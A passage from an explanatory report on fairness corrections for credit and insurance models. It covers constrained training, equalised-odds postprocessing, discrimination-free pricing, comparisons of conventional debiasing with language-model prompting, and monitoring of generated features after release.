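Another approach is to include the fairness requirement in the training itself. The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) looks for a classifier that makes as few errors as possible while each group's approval rate stays within a distance ε of the overall rate. It minimises

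error + Σ λ_k × (violation_k − ε),

where each λ_k is a penalty for breaking one of the constraints.

Training alternates between two steps, which *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes as a learner and an auditor. The learner trains an ordinary classifier in which each mistake has its own penalty. The auditor then measures the approval rates and raises the penalty for the constraint the classifier violates most. If group A's approval rate is too high, approving someone from A is penalized more in the next round. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. The 2026 paper extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as an insurer's risk bands.

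*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that keeping each group's rate within ε of the overall rate still allows a gap of up to 2ε between two groups, because one can be ε above the overall rate and the other ε below it. A lender that wants a gap of at most 5 points should therefore set ε to 2.5 points.

With "stable occupation" as the only input, the best mixture of rules approves every applicant with a "yes" and a random 80% of those with a "no". The gap shrinks to 5 points, but only 75.7% of decisions are correct, barely more than the 75.0% from approving everyone. If the group is not an input, the only way to narrow the gap is to use the feature less.

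The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* has more options when there are several features. In the paper's experiments, it matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and adjusting a trained model's decisions, within statistical uncertainty.

### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

The lender can also leave the model alone and change some of its decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to do this for equalised odds. The new decision depends only on the old one and the person's group, so the lender has to choose four approval probabilities, one for "yes" and one for "no" in each group. With y and n for these two probabilities, the rates are:

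- Group A: true-positive rate 0.90y + 0.10n, false-positive rate 0.40y + 0.60n
- Group B: true-positive rate 0.70y + 0.30n, false-positive rate 0.20y + 0.80n

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate must each be the same in both groups. One solution is to approve 83.3% of A's predicted "yes" cases and none of its predicted "no" cases, and to approve all of B's predicted "yes" cases and 16.7% of its predicted "no" cases. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.33.

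Only 72.9% of these decisions are correct, fewer than if the lender approved everyone. Approving everyone also satisfies equalised odds, since both rates are then 1 in both groups. Software that maximises accuracy under this constraint would therefore approve everyone, which makes the feature pointless. But if a default costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, as in the German credit data, the randomised rule costs about half as much as approving everyone.

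The randomised rule achieves equality mainly by treating group A worse. It refuses 60 good borrowers in A whom the lender would otherwise have approved, and approves only about 18 more in B. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that, in general, the adjusted decisions perform no better than those for the weakest group, and often worse. Here the adjustment lowers the average of the true-positive rate and the share of defaulters refused from 0.75 to 0.71 in each group.

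Randomness is also hard to justify to the people affected. One in six people in A with a "yes" is refused because of a random draw, while others with the same data get a loan. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) addresses this conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement and has smaller drawbacks. The lender can meet it by approving everyone with a "yes" and two thirds of the people in B with a "no". This raises B's true-positive rate to 0.90 without refusing anyone in A who previously got a loan. But it also gives loans to 80 more people in B who will default, which harms them as well as the lender.

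These are the results of the different remedies, where a negative gap favours group B:

| Remedy | Correct decisions | Approval gap | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 25 points | 0.20 |
| Constrained training | 75.7% | 5 points | 0.04 |
| Equalised odds | 72.9% | 4 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 77.5% | −5 points | 0 |
| Corrected list | 81.3% | 17 points | 0.10 |
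| Corrected list, then equal opportunity | 79.1% | −2 points | 0 |

The last row is more accurate than the original feature and has no gap in true-positive rates. Correcting the feature first reduces the adjustment needed. Hardt and colleagues argue that their approach gives decision makers a reason to look for better features, because it shifts more of the burden of poor predictions onto them. The table supports this, although good borrowers in A bear part of that burden under equalised odds.

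The main obstacle is that the lender needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. For American consumer loans, using race or sex this way would generally be illegal. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines the use of estimated groups, which only partly solves the technical problem. If the lender applied the randomised rule using an estimate that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates would both be about 7 percentage points instead of 0.

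### Discrimination-free pricing

Insurers can use a method that needs the protected attribute to build the model but not to price a new customer. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, start from μ(x, g), the expected claims of people with features x in group g. An ordinary model without the protected attribute in effect averages over the groups using their shares among people with the same features:

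ordinary price(x) = Σ_g P(g | x) × μ(x, g).

The price is therefore partly based on a guess about the customer's group. The *discrimination-free price* uses the groups' shares among all customers instead:

discrimination-free price(x) = Σ_g P(g) × μ(x, g).

In an invented example, female smokers make 0.241 claims a year and male smokers 0.167. Women are 85% of the smokers but 45% of all customers. The ordinary model predicts 0.229 claims a year for a smoker, because smoking in effect acts as a proxy for being a woman. The discrimination-free prediction, which weights the two rates by women's and men's shares of all customers, is 0.200.

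For the lender, expected repayment takes the place of expected claims. Among people with a "yes", 90.0% repay in A and 89.1% in B, and the groups are the same size, so the new prediction is the simple average:

| | Ordinary prediction | Discrimination-free prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable occupation: yes | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| Stable occupation: no | 0.446 | 0.433 |
| Employer rating: high | 0.78 | 0.75 |
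| Employer rating: low | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The method hardly changes the predictions from "stable occupation", but it completely removes the employer rating's effect. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two kinds of price are identical if the outcome doesn't depend on the protected attribute once the other features are known. This is almost true of "stable occupation". Burning Cost therefore suggests using the method to test how much of a generated feature's effect on premiums would remain.

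A feature can pass this test and still contain a serious mistake. The home care workers' prediction falls from 0.446 to 0.433, although 85% of them repay. Applying the method to individual job titles wouldn't work, because all the home care workers are in group B and there is no repayment rate for home care workers in group A. Lindholm and colleagues discuss the same problem for degrees from a girls' college, which no man has. An insurer can drop such a feature or assume that the difference between men and women is the same as for other degrees, but it can't check that assumption.

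The new prices may also fail to cover the claims. In the smoking example, the predictions add up to 110.77 claims, but customers made 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by counting women as 48.3% of customers when averaging, instead of 44.8%.

Discrimination-free prices can still differ considerably between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which expected claims depend only on a permitted feature, so the price is free of proxy discrimination. That price still violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Demographic parity would forbid one insurer to use the feature because it correlates with the protected attribute among its customers, while a competitor with a different mix of customers could use it.

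This is a good argument against requiring demographic parity for every price. But the example assumes that the feature measures risk correctly, which is often in doubt when a language model generated the feature. There is also more than one way to remove a protected attribute's influence. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) gives an example in which a newer method charges the riskiest customers more than the best estimate for the costlier group.

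### Conventional methods compared with language models

Lenders that let a language model make the prediction itself can also try to reduce bias through the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight conventional methods for reducing bias with eight that choose or alter the examples in a prompt. It tests them on the Adult, Compas and Taiwanese credit datasets, with two protected attributes in each. The conventional methods corrected four kinds of model, such as random forests, while the prompt methods used GPT-4o-mini with 16 examples per prompt.

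With the conventional methods, the average demographic parity difference was 48.3% smaller than with the language model, the equal opportunity difference was 59.6% smaller, and accuracy was 11.1% higher. Much of the fairness advantage comes from Compas with race as the protected attribute, where the language model did especially badly. Without that case, the two differences would be about 31% and 35% smaller than with the language model.

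The results for Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, show how much the methods differ:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, uncorrected | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Changing correlations in the data | 0.845 | 0.133 | 0.028 |
| Adversarial training | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| Equalising error rates afterwards | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 |
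| Changing borderline decisions | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 |
| Language model, no examples | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
| Language model, best search for examples | 0.817 | 0.088 | 0.028 |

Adversarial training penalises a model if a second model can infer the protected attribute from the first model's predictions. It reduced the demographic parity difference by almost three quarters but more than doubled the equal opportunity difference. A lender should therefore choose its fairness measure before choosing a method.

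The last row's search for examples compares well with the conventional methods on fairness, so the averages don't mean that every conventional method is better. But the search was unreliable. On Compas, it widened the equal opportunity difference between men and women from 0.149 to 0.222.

Stronger language models didn't change the overall result. Li and colleagues repeated the tests on Adult with GPT-5 and three other recent models, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Fine-tuning two small language models on all the training data helped considerably but didn't make them significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

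Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies were more optimistic because they tested on data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. On the Adult dataset, the average demographic parity difference was 138% larger when the test data had the natural proportions. Kamiran and Calders avoided this problem in 2011 by changing only the training data and testing on unmodified data.

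Prompts may be more useful when a lender has very few labelled cases. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small Llama model using an optimised prompt with a conventional model trained on 50 people's records. On the Adult dataset, the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions was 0.94 for Llama and 0.57 for the conventional model, with similar accuracy. But they chose the prompt partly by its fairness on the test data, so 0.94 is probably too high.

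None of these experiments used generated features. The conventional methods should still work on tables that include such features, because they don't depend on who or what created the columns, but they can't correct a feature that describes people inaccurately.

### Fitting a fair classifier to a language model's answers

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, did test corrections on features from a language model. Their method is for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights and internal calculations users can't access, and it has three steps:

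1. Write prompts for the outcome and the protected attribute. One prompt might ask whether a person earns more than $50,000. Two others ask for the person's race, assuming first that the income is above $50,000 and then that it isn't.
2. Record the probabilities that the language model gives to the possible answers.
3. Use people whose outcome and group are known to correct these probabilities, then train a small classifier on them with a conventional fairness method, such as the constrained training described above.

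The method doesn't change the language model. With two groups and two outcomes, the model produces only four features per person, which replace 97 columns in the Adult dataset. Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models, and generally got a better balance of accuracy and fairness than without a correction.

Having few features helps when there is little training data. In tests on Adult with two Llama models, the four features gave the best results when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more data, classifiers trained on the original columns did better, because four numbers leave out much of the table's information. A lender with years of loan records would therefore probably do better with its original columns.

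In most cases, leaving out the predictions of the protected attribute made the results worse. One exception was Compas, where the language model was poor at predicting race. The method deliberately creates the kind of proxy that the tests in earlier sections are meant to detect. Its aim is to reduce gaps between groups, but an American lender that used it would be designing a feature to predict race and using that feature in credit decisions. Under the 2026 federal rule, this could count as intentional discrimination.

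The study is also only partial evidence about features like "stable occupation", which describe a person and which a downstream model combines with other columns. The study's features are instead the language model's guesses about the outcome and the group. The corrections in this section remain untested on descriptive features.

### An agent that applies the corrections

Dai and colleagues' FairAgent uses a language model to choose and apply conventional corrections. The user uploads a table, and the system suggests protected attributes, a fairness measure and a method, all of which the user can change. It then trains an uncorrected model for comparison and adjusts the corrected model's settings until the fairness gap is close to the user's target.

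Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent on Adult and on records of about 27,000 American law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. The target was a gap of 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01. They combined five language models with two correction methods and two fairness measures. All 40 gaps were between 0.04 and 0.06, though 23 were slightly above 0.05. Accuracy on Adult was between 82% and 85%. On the law school data it was about 90%, except for one result of 72.5%.

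The choice of language model made little difference to the gaps, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the conventional methods. The published tables don't give the gaps before correction, so they don't show how much FairAgent reduced them. Dai and colleagues also judge the system by how close the gap is to the target of 0.05. A lender should treat that target as a maximum, since a gap of 0.02 at the same accuracy would be better.

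FairAgent fills in missing values with averages that take demographic subgroups into account. A woman whose income is missing might get the average income of other women in the data. This can make the estimate more accurate, but it also puts information about her sex into the income column, where a later check for protected columns wouldn't find it. The experiments used ordinary tables, so they don't show how FairAgent would handle features written by another language model.

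### Monitoring after release

A correction can stop working when the feature changes. Suppose the lender adopts the randomised rule for equalised odds and later corrects the entry for home care workers. If it keeps the old approval probabilities, B's true-positive rate rises to 0.83 while A's stays at 0.75. This reopens the gap, now 8 points in B's favour, so the lender has to recalculate the probabilities whenever it changes the list.

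The feature can also change without the lender's decision, for example when a vendor updates its language model. The lender can prevent this by storing the value for each job title and using the model only for new titles. A person should review the new entries, since new mistakes will appear there. If the model scores letters or other free text, the lender has no fixed list to store. It can instead keep a few hundred letters with values that people have checked, score them again every month and after each update, and compare the results with the checked values separately for each group.

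Burning Cost recommends comparing the pricing model with and without each generated feature, both before release and after every refit on new data. One warning sign is a feature that increases the R-squared for predicting a protected attribute by more than one percentage point. "Stable occupation" would trigger this warning, since it adds three points to the employer rating. Another warning sign is a feature that raises premiums in poor neighbourhoods relative to rich ones, even if it improves overall accuracy.

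Approval rates are available immediately, but they fluctuate. If the lender has 100 applicants a month, half from each group, a true gap of 25 points will usually appear as anything from 7 to 43 points. With three months of data, the range narrows to about 15 to 35. A monthly alarm would therefore go off often for no reason or miss real changes, so it makes more sense to combine several months. The comparison of Shapley values between groups that Mougan Navarro proposed can also be done before anyone has repaid, but it has the same problem with small samples.

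The lender gets repayment data much later, and only for people who got a loan, so it can discover a mistake like the one about home care workers only if it approves some people it would normally refuse. If it approved a random sixth of all applicants with a "no", about 7 of the 40 home care workers would get loans, and about 6 of those would repay. If home care workers were like other people with a "no", the chance of a result this good would be 3%. But a lender with 50 occupations of this size would expect one or two to look this good by luck, so it should check the result on later applicants before changing the list.
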